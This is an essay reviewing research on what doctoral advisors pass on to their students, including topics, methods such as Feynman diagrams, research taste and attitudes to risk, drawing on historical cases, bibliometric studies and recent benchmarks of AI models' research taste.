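Freeman Dyson spread the diagrams. He was a young English mathematician who had come to Cornell to study with Bethe. He talked with Feynman for months and drove across the country with him that summer. In the autumn he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and soon wrote two papers that gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and translating them into mathematics. These came out before Feynman's own papers on the subject.

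The institute had just begun to take large numbers of postdocs. Dyson arrived with 11 other young theorists, and because their building was unfinished, they shared one office for much of the term. He taught them the method and organised joint calculations. Two of them, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated a small correction to the electron's magnetism, which would have been close to hopeless before the method existed.

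The postdocs then took jobs around the country and taught their own students. Kaiser counted the articles in the main American physics journal that used the diagrams between 1949 and 1954. More than four-fifths came from the Princeton postdocs or people they had trained. The articles had 114 authors, over 80 per cent of whom were still graduate students or postdocs when they took up the method. Most older physicists never learned it.

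People did without the diagrams in places where no one from this network had settled, even years after Dyson's instructions were in print. One of the original postdocs advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody nearby could teach him the diagrams. In the winter of 1950, three young physicists who used the diagrams exchanged long letters to find out why they kept getting different answers to the same calculation.

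This is strong evidence that written rules were not enough for most people. What they lacked is less clear. Some of it was tacit knowledge, such as a feel for which diagrams matter and where mistakes are likely. But working beside Dyson also gave people a reason to believe the method was worth months of effort, which is closer to research taste. Departments that hired a Princeton postdoc may also have been keener on the new physics already.

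One exception was a small group of Soviet physicists who learned the diagrams from publications alone because the Cold War had cut them off from their American colleagues. They became competent at one kind of calculation but did not pick up the looser, improvised uses that were common among physicists who knew one another. So physicists could learn the rules from publications, but they usually needed personal contact to get a sense of what else the diagrams might be good for.

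### Different uses in different places

Physicists also changed the diagrams as they passed them on. Fewer than 20 per cent of the articles in Kaiser's sample used them for the kind of calculation Feynman and Dyson had designed them for. More than half dealt with the forces inside the atomic nucleus, where the original justification fails. Those forces are so strong that each additional exchange contributes more than the last, so the sum can't be cut short after a few terms. Feynman warned a colleague in 1951 not to believe such calculations.

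Young physicists kept using the drawings anyway and found other purposes for them. Some treated them as pictures of real collisions and used them to sort the new particles accelerators were producing. Others used them to guess quickly which of two processes would be more common.

How physicists used Feynman diagrams depended on who had trained them. Kroll's students at Columbia kept to Dyson's rules, which mattered less at Rochester. In Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew and his group separated the diagrams from the theory behind them and tried to use them to build a replacement for that theory. The drawings also came to look different in each place, so an expert could often tell from a diagram where its author had trained.

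A method can therefore pass from one generation of researchers to the next without the problems it was made for. A measure of topic overlap detects shared problems, not shared methods, so it would have missed much of what Dyson's postdocs passed on to their students. A family tree of doctoral advisors and students would have missed it too, because Dyson never took a doctorate, Feynman was not his advisor, and the crucial teaching took place among postdocs of about the same age.

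### Lasers that would not lase

Experimental work is a clearer test, because a machine either works or doesn't. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian laboratory that first built it. The builders were trained scientists, and the design had been published.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins says that those who relied on written articles built something that looked like a laser but "wouldn't lase". The design included a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a long wire up to the top electrode. A long wire resists sudden changes in current, so the pulse of electricity came too slowly. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor raised close to the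 electrode on an awkward metal frame, and they built the same frame.

The builders did not understand that the length of the wire mattered, and visitors could copy the frame without knowing what it was for. Once somebody has worked out the reason, they can pass it on in one sentence, and the knowledge is no longer tacit. Knowing how to adapt Feynman's diagrams to a new problem is harder to put in a sentence, and probably takes longer to learn from someone.

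The laser builders were also not students, and anything they gained came from visits rather than years of supervision. Learning a new technique seems to depend on personal contact. A doctorate is only one way to get that contact, though for most researchers it is the longest and closest they will ever have.

### Do lineages keep others out?

If a technique passes mainly between people who know each other, outsiders are at a disadvantage. A famous scientist with many former students may also discourage them from entering a subject. The physicist Max Planck said that new scientific truths win when their opponents die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

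One study compared the small subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with those of similar eminent scientists who lived. It defined the subfields using software that finds closely related articles. Such deaths are seldom related to the state of the subfield.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published about a fifth less in the star's subfield, while the number of articles there by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8 per cent. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely than usual to become highly cited. Many came from other subfields and had not been the star's direct rivals.

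Few of the stars had sat on grant committees or edited journals shortly before they died, which suggests that most had not been blocking competitors directly. The economists think that outsiders mostly stayed away by choice, because it seemed unwise to challenge a dominant figure in that person's own field. They also found fewer newcomers where the star's surviving collaborators held influential positions or where the subfield was especially close-knit. In those subfields, a lineage, or something like one, did seem to keep outsiders away after its founder died.

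Koschnick cites this work as evidence that senior academics can slow the adoption of new ideas by junior ones. That is a fair reading, but not all the co-authors were students. Many were probably trainees, since the head of a life sciences laboratory is usually a co-author on its students' and postdocs' papers. Others were colleagues of equal standing. The co-authors' output may also have fallen for a simpler reason than the loss of leadership, because a laboratory often closes when its head dies and the grants end.

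The rise among outsiders is harder to explain away. It implies that the star's presence had been holding back some good research. The size of the loss to the whole field is uncertain, because the same people might have been doing equally good work elsewhere.

### How the inheritance fades

It is now fairly well settled that students take over some of their teachers' subjects, and not only because like-minded people find each other. The average effect in the best study is small. New methods depend more on personal contact than subjects do, at least in the cases historians have examined, though historians may have picked those cases because contact was so important in them.

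There is much less evidence about how long any of this lasts. Manzo divided the papers of 1,286 former students into an earlier and a later half, and found that the distance from the advisor's writing grew by 7.1 per cent, from 0.0526 to 0.0563. Strangers in the same field are about 0.083 apart on the same scale, so by this measure the students lost roughly an eighth of their original resemblance to their advisors.

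This decline doesn't refute the idea that students choose advisors who already write like them, although Manzo argues that it does. A student who chose a similar advisor at 23 may have changed by 40, and papers written around the same time tend to resemble each other anyway. Students also have reasons to move away from an advisor's topic, including the possible effect on their careers. The decline is consistent with advisors having the most influence early on, but it would look much the same if advisors had no influence.

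A teacher's influence should fade much faster across generations. Koschnick's main estimate for Oxford is that doubling a teacher's share of work in a subject raises the student's share by 3 per cent. If each generation influences the next at the same rate, the share of the student's own students rises by only about 0.1 per cent. Even the 15 per cent estimate from the visitors' appointments falls to around 2 per cent in the second generation. This calculation is crude, and a single devoted advisor may have far more influence than the average fellow of an Oxford college. But a preference for a subject would need much stronger influence than this, or continual selection of like-minded students, to last several generations.

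Methods can last longer because people outside the lineage adopt them. By the mid-1950s, textbooks contained tables that matched each part of a Feynman diagram to its mathematical expression, and physicists can now download programs that draw and evaluate the diagrams automatically. Using the diagrams, which in 1950 was good evidence of who had trained a physicist, is now evidence only that someone has studied physics.

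## What do successful advisors pass on besides their topics?

Eminent scientists often say that their teachers gave them a sense of what good research looks like, and that this was more general and lasting than a subject or a method. Students drift away from their advisors' subjects, and the best methods end up in textbooks, where anyone can learn them.

Hans Krebs is a well-known example. He won a Nobel Prize in 1953 for discovering the citric acid cycle, the loop of reactions through which cells extract energy from food. In a 1967 lecture in Newcastle, he credited his prize to having had an outstanding teacher at the critical stage of his career. That teacher was the biochemist Otto Warburg, with whom he had worked in Berlin between the ages of 25 and 29. Krebs was then a physician employed as an assistant, according to Harnack House's *Hans Krebs*. Warburg won his own Nobel Prize in 1931,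 shortly after Krebs left.

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of all American Nobel laureates who won between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 who were living in the United States. By her count, 48 of the 92 laureates had worked as students or assistants under someone who also won a Nobel Prize. Her interviewees mostly played down the facts they had learned from these masters and talked instead about standards, ways of thinking and a feel for which problems mattered, which is close to what this report calls research taste.

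Laureates supervise only a tiny share of young scientists, so 48 out of 92 is far more than chance would produce. But laureates could pick their assistants from many applicants, and ambitious young people sought them out. Zuckerman also found that future laureates accumulated advantages during their careers, which widened the gap between them and other scientists. A famous teacher can provide some of these advantages even if the student learns nothing from them.

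Max Perutz, who shared the 1962 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on the structure of proteins, described receiving both kinds of help in *True Science*, in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the physicist W. L. Bragg taught him a lot and also used his reputation to secure support for the research during the long, lean years before it succeeded. A student who got only the support might still win a prize and sincerely credit the teaching.

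In economics, past laureates can nominate candidates for the prize. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) reports a comparison of economists who won with others on lists of likely winners. The best strategy for winning was to have a Nobel laureate among one's former students. Among economists who deserved the prize, having studied under a laureate lowered the chance of getting it. But a great teacher may help a student become a serious candidate, so this second result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that skill passes from teacher to student.

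### Students of future prizewinners

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) looked for advisors who would win a major scientific prize but had not won it yet, like Warburg when Krebs worked for him. Their data cover 37,157 advisors and students, who published 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017.

They matched each future prizewinner with other advisors who looked the same on 11 measures: field, gender, year of first paper, number of papers, citations, h-index (a score that combines papers and citations), average standing of their journals, number of students, number of co-authors, research topics and university rank. Where a measure changes over time, they matched it year by year, from the first paper to the year of the prize.

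Advisors with the same record and reputation should attract equally able students. If the future prizewinner's students still do better, that advisor probably had some ability that the 11 measures missed, and passed it on. Ma and colleagues think this ability is a skill in doing and communicating exceptional research, which must have existed before the prize. To keep the advisor's later fame from helping students get started, they included only students who graduated before the prize, then repeated the comparison with those who graduated at least ten years before it.

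The table shows how many times more likely these students were to succeed than the students of matched advisors who won nothing. The regression column gives odds ratios, which are nearly the same as ratios of probabilities when events are rare. Its ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome for the student | Graduated before the prize | Graduated ten or more years before | Regression estimate |
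|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.9) |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) |

The first two columns are raw ratios. The regression compares students within each group of matched advisors and adjusts for other differences between them, including the student's university, citations, number of co-authors and how many students the advisor had before them. This reduces the apparent advantage by more than half, but a student of a future prizewinner is still about twice as likely to win a prize. That is a better estimate to take from this study than the unadjusted fivefold ratio.

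The future prizewinners' students also started more slowly. For about the first ten years after graduation, they had fewer papers and citations than the comparison group, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. They then overtook the comparison group and stayed ahead.

### Is it a hidden skill?

Ma and colleagues checked whether the two groups of students were similar when they graduated. The two groups got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank and went on to supervise similar numbers of students. The researchers also obtained test results from Mensa for a smaller sample, in which the two groups had similar IQs.

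These checks would not detect a difference in taste. A student who cares about deep problems and one who wants quick publications can have the same IQ and get the same first job. Young researchers choosing a laboratory also hear things that citation counts don't show, such as which professor's unfinished work excites the rest of the department. If students with good taste recognise it in an advisor before prize committees do, matching on public records will not remove the effect of students choosing advisors by taste.

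Students may also contribute to their advisors' success. If a student makes a major discovery in an advisor's laboratory, both are likely to win prizes. In the data, this would look as if the advisor had taught the student a hidden skill, even if the idea was the student's. The finding about economists with successful students fits this explanation, although a student's later prize might also draw attention to the teacher.

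Sponsorship could also explain some of the gap. Students who graduated ten years before their advisor's prize didn't get an early boost from the advisor's fame, but they could have benefited from it later. Scientists tend to win major prizes late in their careers, so many of these students probably won theirs after their advisor had become a laureate with influence over nominations.

The regressions give only a hint of this. Members of the National Academy of Sciences elect new members, and having an advisor in the Academy multiplied a student's odds of election by about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for having a future prizewinner as advisor. An advisor in the Academy multiplied the odds of winning a prize by 1.5, compared with 2.1 for a future prizewinner. But the margins of error overlap, and members of the Academy may also be better teachers.

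Ma and colleagues also adjust for citations, which removes part of the benefit they want to measure, because a student whose advisor makes them a better scientist should be cited more. The regression then estimates the extra chance of a prize among students whose work is cited equally often, and recognition could explain that as easily as quality. The estimate of 2.1 may therefore understate everything the advisor did for the student and overstate what the student learned.

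The slow start is the best evidence that advisors pass on something like taste. Favouritism would normally help most early in a career, when a scientist has little else to show. Someone who had learned to choose harder problems might well publish less for a decade and more afterwards. But a student who was already patient and ambitious at 22 would follow the same path, and might prefer an advisor who was too.

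Knowing whether an advisor will later win a prize helps little in predicting which students will win one. Adding this information to the model raised the share of variation explained from 34 to 35 per cent. Most of the model's predictive power comes from other information, especially about the students.

### Staying close to the advisor or moving away

If advisors pass on a general skill, their students should be able to use it on other subjects. Ma and colleagues found that students who won prizes did tend to work on different topics from their advisors and to write a smaller share of their papers with them. The size of the second effect is unclear. For each additional tenth of a student's papers written with the advisor, the odds of winning a prize fall by about 14 per cent according to the article's text, but by about 24 per cent according to its results table.

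Advisors may see this differently. In an older study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors named their most successful protégés, and they overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were essentially identical to their own.

Career length also skews the figures on shared papers. Suppose two students each write five papers with their advisor. One leaves research after ten papers, so half are shared. The other stays for 40 years and writes 100, so a twentieth are shared. The second student is much more likely to win a prize, but not because they avoided their advisor. Long careers also leave more time to find new topics, and success brings the money and security to try them, so independence may be partly a result of success.

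Other research seems to point in the opposite direction. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, Ding and colleagues studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained in the labs of 5,632 advisors between 1985 and 2009. Those whose research overlapped heavily with their advisor's had consistently better funding early in their careers. Ding and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, which is easier to pass on between people who work on the same things. They also found tentative signs that the benefit has limits, because young scientists have to show independence and may compete with their advisors.

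Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Exaptation* that an intermediate distance is best. They used about half a million mentorship records involving some 80,000 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. In evolutionary biology, "exaptation" means that a feature that evolved for one purpose later came to serve another. They think an advisor's knowledge similarly comes to serve a new purpose when a student uses it.

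For each advisor and student, researchers linked two papers whenever another paper cited both. They treated each large cluster of linked papers as a topic, and measured the distance between the two people as the average number of links it took to get from one person's papers to the other's. In all three fields, students' career citations rose with distance up to a point and then fell. The most-cited fifth of students were more likely than the rest to combine their advisors' topics with new ones, and slightly less likely to have worked only on new ones.

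Xing and colleagues also separated advisors' main topics, which took up most of their papers, from their minor ones. About 37 per cent of students earned more citations than their advisors only in the advisors' minor topics, while about 1 per cent did so only in the main topics. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since advisors published most on their main topics. Still, it suggests that an advisor's taste could help a student when the advisor notices a promising side question, has no time to pursue it and hands it over.

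These studies disagree partly because they look at different stages of a career. Reviewers of a young scientist's first grant application want to know that the applicant can do the work, and the advisor's field is where the applicant can prove it. A prize committee wants a contribution that clearly belongs to one person. Staying close to an advisor could therefore help a scientist win a first grant at 32 but hurt their chances of a prize at 50.

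In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined 239,931 pairs of advisors and students in the biosciences and counted the students' papers in highly cited journals. Students who kept working on their training topics in the first three years after training later published more in those journals, but continuing with the same topics became less favourable over longer periods. Students who did well during training typically wrote a large share of their papers with their advisor, but writing a large share together was associated with fewer papers in highly cited journals afterwards.

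| Study | Outcome | Pattern among the more successful students |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Funding early in the career | High overlap with the advisor |
| Zeng and colleagues | Papers in highly cited journals, 4 to 20 years after training | Kept their own training topics for the first three years |
| Xing and colleagues | Citations over a career of at least 30 years | Moderate distance from the advisor |
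| Ma and colleagues | Prizes and election to the Academy | Different topics from the advisor's |

Zeng and colleagues measured whether students kept their own topics, not whether those topics matched the advisor's, although the two usually coincide during training. All the results are correlations, because nobody assigned students to stay or leave.

Differences between fields probably matter as well. Xing and colleagues found that writing papers with the advisor in the first five years was associated with more career citations in chemistry and neuroscience, but fewer in physics. But these differences cannot be the whole explanation, because biomedicine is also one of the four fields Ma and colleagues studied.

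Dropouts make it harder to tell how much independence helps. Xing and colleagues estimated the inverted U using only people with careers of at least 30 years, so their results exclude any student who left the advisor's subject at once, failed to get a grant and quit research. If such cases are common, leaving the advisor's subject looks safer in studies of long careers than it is for a new graduate.

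### How many students a student goes on to train

Advisors might pass on the habit of training other researchers. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, asked whether mathematicians with many students produce students who also train many. They used the Mathematics Genealogy Project's records of 7,259 people who graduated between 1900 and 1960. The number of students a mathematician trains is a rough sign of success, since those who trained more also published more and were more likely to belong to the National Academy of Sciences.

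Malmgren and colleagues compared the real family tree of mathematicians with 1,000 scrambled versions to see what would happen if advisors made no difference. In each version, a computer swapped advisors among people who had graduated in the same year, while keeping every mathematician's graduation year and number of students the same.

Simple copying would mean that advisors with many students produce students who train many, and advisors with few produce students who train few. They found something else:

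| Advisor | Students trained by the advisor's students, compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| Trained fewer than 3 people | 37% more |
| Trained 10 or more, first third of career | 29% more |
| Trained 10 or more, last third of career | 31% fewer |

For example, if the average graduate of a given year trained four people, graduates in the first row would train about 5.5, those in the second about 5.2 and those in the third about 2.8.

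The most useful evidence is the contrast between the early and late students of the same prolific advisors. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern across four sciences, where advisors' later students were less likely to win prizes than their earlier ones. A fixed gift for training people can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same advisor. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy advisors may give each student less attention over time. Alternatively, the most ambitious students may seek out rising advisors, while less ambitious ones prefer established names.

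The result for advisors with only one or two students is odder. Perhaps these advisors taught with unusual care, or their students had a talent for teaching. The result could also come from the records' bias towards famous people, because an obscure advisor with a single student is more likely to be in the database if that student became prominent. Scrambling the tree would not remove this bias.

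Malmgren and colleagues counted students and did not measure how well anyone taught them. Even so, their figures are a reason not to assume that an advisor passes on the same habits to every student. What a student gets from an advisor may depend as much on when they worked together as on who the advisor was.

### Can anyone measure taste?

So far the evidence for inherited taste has come from recollections and from success, which has many causes. A direct test would ask people to judge research before anyone knows how it will turn out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a test for AI safety research in *TASTE*, mainly to see whether AI models could make these judgments. To score the models, they first had to find out how much human researchers agree.

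The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, in sets of three that addressed the same question. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set and scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. After the discussions, they agreed 49 per cent of the time, so discussion did not produce general agreement. Agreement was higher, at 68 per cent, for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, but these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

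The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. A stricter calculation, limited to the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent. Researchers in this field therefore seem to share some taste, but mainly in the clearest cases.

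The recorded discussions show why people disagreed. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
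| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The first two causes, which account for 44 per cent of cases, are differences in taste in the ordinary sense, and an advisor could plausibly influence both. Misreading and confusing text are noise, and more time might have removed much of it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Advisors and students usually have months to argue about a project.

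Ten researchers, many of them early in their careers, are also too few to represent a field. The test rewards agreement, but good taste sometimes means being right when most colleagues are wrong. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so we can't know whether the proposals that researchers preferred would have produced better research.

The best AI model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others did little better than chance. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, the models often responded with crude rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A student could similarly pick up an advisor's favourite methods without the judgement behind them.

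Other researchers score taste by how ideas fare later. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on citations to judge which research ideas would have more impact. The model kept its advantage when they compared papers with similar authors, institutions, dates and topics, so something about the ideas themselves seems to be predictable. But citations partly measure fashion. *TastyBench* tested models on how quickly papers gather citations, and says this measure may be flawed for judging taste.

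*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that the same research communities later published. The proposals matched the papers more closely in broad direction than in concrete approach. Human students may also find it easier to learn which subjects matter than how to tackle them, but the study did not test this.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured results directly. They gave people and AI models the same eight AI research problems and the same computing budget. Participants designed experiments one at a time, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Reaching a given result in half the computing time counted as having twice the experimental taste. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high as a baseline made up of the best human attempt at each problem from among 24 experts, with a margin of error from 1.15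 to 4.37.

This is a much firmer measure than agreement among judges, but it covers a narrower skill. The problems were fixed in advance and feedback was quick. The test did not include choosing the problem, which Zuckerman's laureates valued highly, and the results of that choice may take decades to appear.

None of these researchers compared people by who had trained them. A study could check whether students of the same advisor agree about proposals more often than other researchers in their field do. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the advisor influenced them, since advisors may choose students for their taste. Some programmes already test research taste. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, asked about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 programme to evaluate a hypothetical research direction as a test of taste, according to its page *Does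 the research-taste work test predict rankings?* MATS could give fellows a similar test at the end of the programme and check whether their answers had moved towards those of their own mentors, which would be a fairly easy way to find out whether taste is taught.

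## Is willingness to take research risks passed on?

Very few studies have measured willingness to take research risks in both advisors and their students. Most of the evidence comes from indirect measures, such as how often scientists change fields, or from other relationships, such as those between parents and children. The main exception is *Risk in science* (Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, 2026), which compared life sciences PhD students in Sweden with their supervisors.

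Researchers combined publication records with a survey of 1,223 students at seven universities, according to Briefly's *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'*, a digest of a news report in Nature. One question asked students how likely they were to take part in a safe project, which was certain to produce a paper in a mid-ranking journal, and in a risky one, which was less likely to succeed but more likely to reach a high-ranking journal.

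Students whose supervisors took more risks also took more themselves. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation among students. The resemblance was stronger when supervisors mentored students more often. It was weaker when students also had mentors outside the lab, according to Slashdot's *PhD Students' Taste For Risk Mirrors Their Supervisors'*. The resemblance lasted for ten years, even among people who had left the university and changed topics, so a shared laboratory or subject can't easily explain it.

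Students may still have chosen supervisors whose attitude to risk they already shared. Shibayama and colleagues matched students on their recorded characteristics and got similar results, though matching can't account for unrecorded traits. They also looked at students whose supervisor was replaced. The longer the first supervisor had stayed, the more the student resembled that person and the less the student resembled the replacement. This is better evidence of influence, because students who lose a supervisor after one year made the same kind of choice at the start as those who lose one after four, so choice alone shouldn't produce a difference between them. But students and supervisors who disagree about risk may also part sooner, which would create the same pattern.

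A survey question about an imaginary project is also a weak test of courage, as one Slashdot reader complained, because a student loses nothing by claiming to be bold. The publication records help because they show what people did, but they leave out projects that failed completely.

Frequent contact may not be enough. *Mentorship and creativity* (2022) reports that creative mentors had more creative PhD students only when the students had a lot of autonomy and room to explore. The two findings are compatible because an advisor can talk to a student every day and still let the student choose the experiment.

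### Parents and children

Economists have measured how risk attitudes are passed on in families more thoroughly than anyone has in research labs. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used a large German household survey in which adults rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. It included answers from 3,331 grown-up children and both of their parents. In an earlier experiment with 450 people, answers to the same question had predicted who would gamble for real money.

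If one parent's willingness to take risks was one standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher. If both parents' were one standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.32 higher, which is as large as the effect of being 15 years younger. The figures hardly changed when Dohmen and colleagues controlled for income, schooling, religion and region. Children who had moved out also resembled their parents, though somewhat less, so the resemblance wasn't just the result of family members agreeing on their answers. Firstborn children resembled their parents more than younger siblings did.

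The coefficient for one parent rises by about half, from 0.16 to 0.24, when the other parent is left out of the calculation, which implies that both parents together explain about 8 per cent of the variation among their children (2 × 0.16 × 0.24). The Swedish result, in which a single supervisor explains 25 per cent, is therefore surprisingly large. Part of the gap may be due to measurement, because one survey answer is a noisy guide to a person's attitude, and noise makes a resemblance look weaker. But students choose their supervisors, unlike children with their parents, so the Swedish figure probably still includes some selection.

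The family results may not carry over to research, for several reasons. One is that parents also pass on genes. *On the Origins of Risk-Taking* compared the stock market investments of Swedish adoptees with those of their biological and adoptive parents, and found that factors before and after birth both mattered. Among adoptees who had some financial wealth, upbringing mattered much more.

Advisors also meet their students as adults. According to the Max Planck Society's *Risk preference is a relatively stable personality trait*, people have a general tendency to take or avoid risks that is fairly stable over time. An advisor who takes on a 24-year-old probably can't change that tendency much.

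But willingness to take risks also varies from one part of life to another, and in an earlier version of their paper, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2006) found that children resembled their parents in fairly specific ways. For example, if parents take more risks on the road than with their savings, their children tend to do the same. Most new students have little experience of research, so an advisor may influence their risk-taking there more than in familiar parts of life, such as driving. Willingness to take risks in research isn't entirely separate from the rest of a person's character, though. Academica's *How academics perceive, consider “risky” research approaches* describes a survey of American academics in which personal risk-taking strongly predicted whether people saw their own research as risky.

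Parents may also prepare their children for a world that differs from their own. In *Preparing Kids for Capitalism*, Doepke and Klasing (2026) found that the correlation between parents' and children's risk tolerance fell by more than a third among East German families after reunification. They think parents who had grown up under communism deliberately encouraged their children to take more risks. A professor who can risk a failed project because their job is permanent might do the reverse, and steer a student who needs papers towards something safer.

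### Moving between fields

The largest study of inherited research style uses breadth, which is a looser stand-in for risk-taking. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, analysed 49 million publications by 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. Simply counting the fields each person had worked in would favour those with long careers and many papers. So they measured how quickly the count grows, using the formula

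F ~ N^β

where N is the number of papers a scientist has published, F is the number of different fields those papers have entered, and ~ means "is proportional to". The exponent β is higher for people who keep moving into new fields. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, and the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. If the constant of proportionality is 1, so that the first paper counts as one field, their totals grow like this:

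| Papers published | Fields entered, β = 0.72 | Fields entered, β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 2.9 |

After 100 papers, the first scientist has entered about 28 fields and the second about three. Each time their output doubles, the number of fields grows by about 65 per cent for the first scientist and 17 per cent for the second. The formula fits most careers fairly well, although the number of fields depends on how finely the fields are divided.

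Lin and colleagues compared the β of 87,840 scientists with that of their advisors, as listed in the Academic Family Tree. The two tended to be similar, so generalists were more likely to train generalists, and specialists to train specialists. The correlation weakened only slightly with the order of an advisor's students and the gap between their careers. It fell by about 0.006 with each later student, so it would be about 0.05 lower for an advisor's tenth student than for the first, and by about 0.001 for each additional year that the advisor's career was ahead of the student's.

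Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that mentors lose influence as they age. But the kind of student an advisor attracts may have changed instead, as with the early and late students of prolific mathematicians.

Shared surroundings are another possible explanation. The share of generalists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined, most sharply in the natural sciences. Two people who entered the same discipline ten years apart would therefore tend to have more similar values of β than two who entered it 40 years apart, even if they had never met. Unlike the Swedish researchers, Lin and colleagues had no cases of replaced supervisors that they could use to test these explanations.

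Breadth is somewhat like risk-taking because it has a downside. Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the broadest quarter published substantially fewer papers a year than the narrowest quarter, but their papers were more likely to be among the 5 per cent most disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it was built on. Late in their careers, the generalists were about as likely to produce papers in that top 5 per cent as specialists were at the start of theirs. The 40-year cutoff leaves out anyone who moved between fields, published too little and lost their job.

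Even so, moving between fields is not the same as taking risks. Andrew Wiles spent years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and could easily have failed, but he didn't have to leave number theory. Hinton and LeCun's long bet on neural networks also kept them mostly in one area. By contrast, a statistician who applies the same reliable test to data from medicine, farming and education enters many fields at little risk. In *Measuring risk in science*, Yin, Wu and Shibayama propose measuring risk by how research recombines existing knowledge, which may be a better measure than movement between fields.

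Disruptiveness is another possible stand-in for risk-taking. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, studied 250,838 pairs of advisors and students at American universities. Students of late-career advisors did slightly more disruptive work than students of early-career advisors, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how disruptive the advisors' own work was. This suggests that students also resemble their advisors in how disruptive their work is. It is weaker evidence about their appetite for risk, because cautious projects can turn out to be disruptive and most bold projects probably aren't.

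### What unusual research costs

A student who has learned boldness from an advisor still has to publish and find a job. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, estimated how well unusual research is rewarded. They built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry, linking two chemicals if they had appeared in the same article. New research can repeat an existing link, link two known chemicals for the first time or introduce a new chemical.

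Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links in published articles were repeats and 14.2 per cent were new. Available new links outnumbered old ones by 22 to 1 at the start of the period and by 188 to 1 at the end, but scientists' choices hardly changed.

Papers with something new in them did earn more citations on average. Foster and colleagues calculated how often such projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations per attempt as projects that only repeat known links. The last column shows these success rates, assuming that 90 per cent of projects that only repeat known links lead to a published paper.

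| Type of project | Average citations in three years | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 90% |
| Adds a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 69% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 58% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that unusual projects succeed this often. If they are right, a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should nearly always choose the safe project. But they had no data on failed projects, so this conclusion depends on their judgement of how common failure is.

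Scientists who want a major prize have more reason to take risks. Foster and colleagues examined 241,176 articles by winners of 137 prizes and found that the winners introduced new chemicals and certain kinds of new link more often than other scientists. We don't see the people who took risks just as often and won nothing, so this doesn't show that taking risks is a good way to win a prize.

The winners' new links are another reason not to treat breadth as risk. They were especially likely to join chemicals within the same cluster of closely related substances, roughly a subfield, and new links within clusters were rarer than new links between them. So in this field, some of the most unusual and successful work was done within a single subfield.

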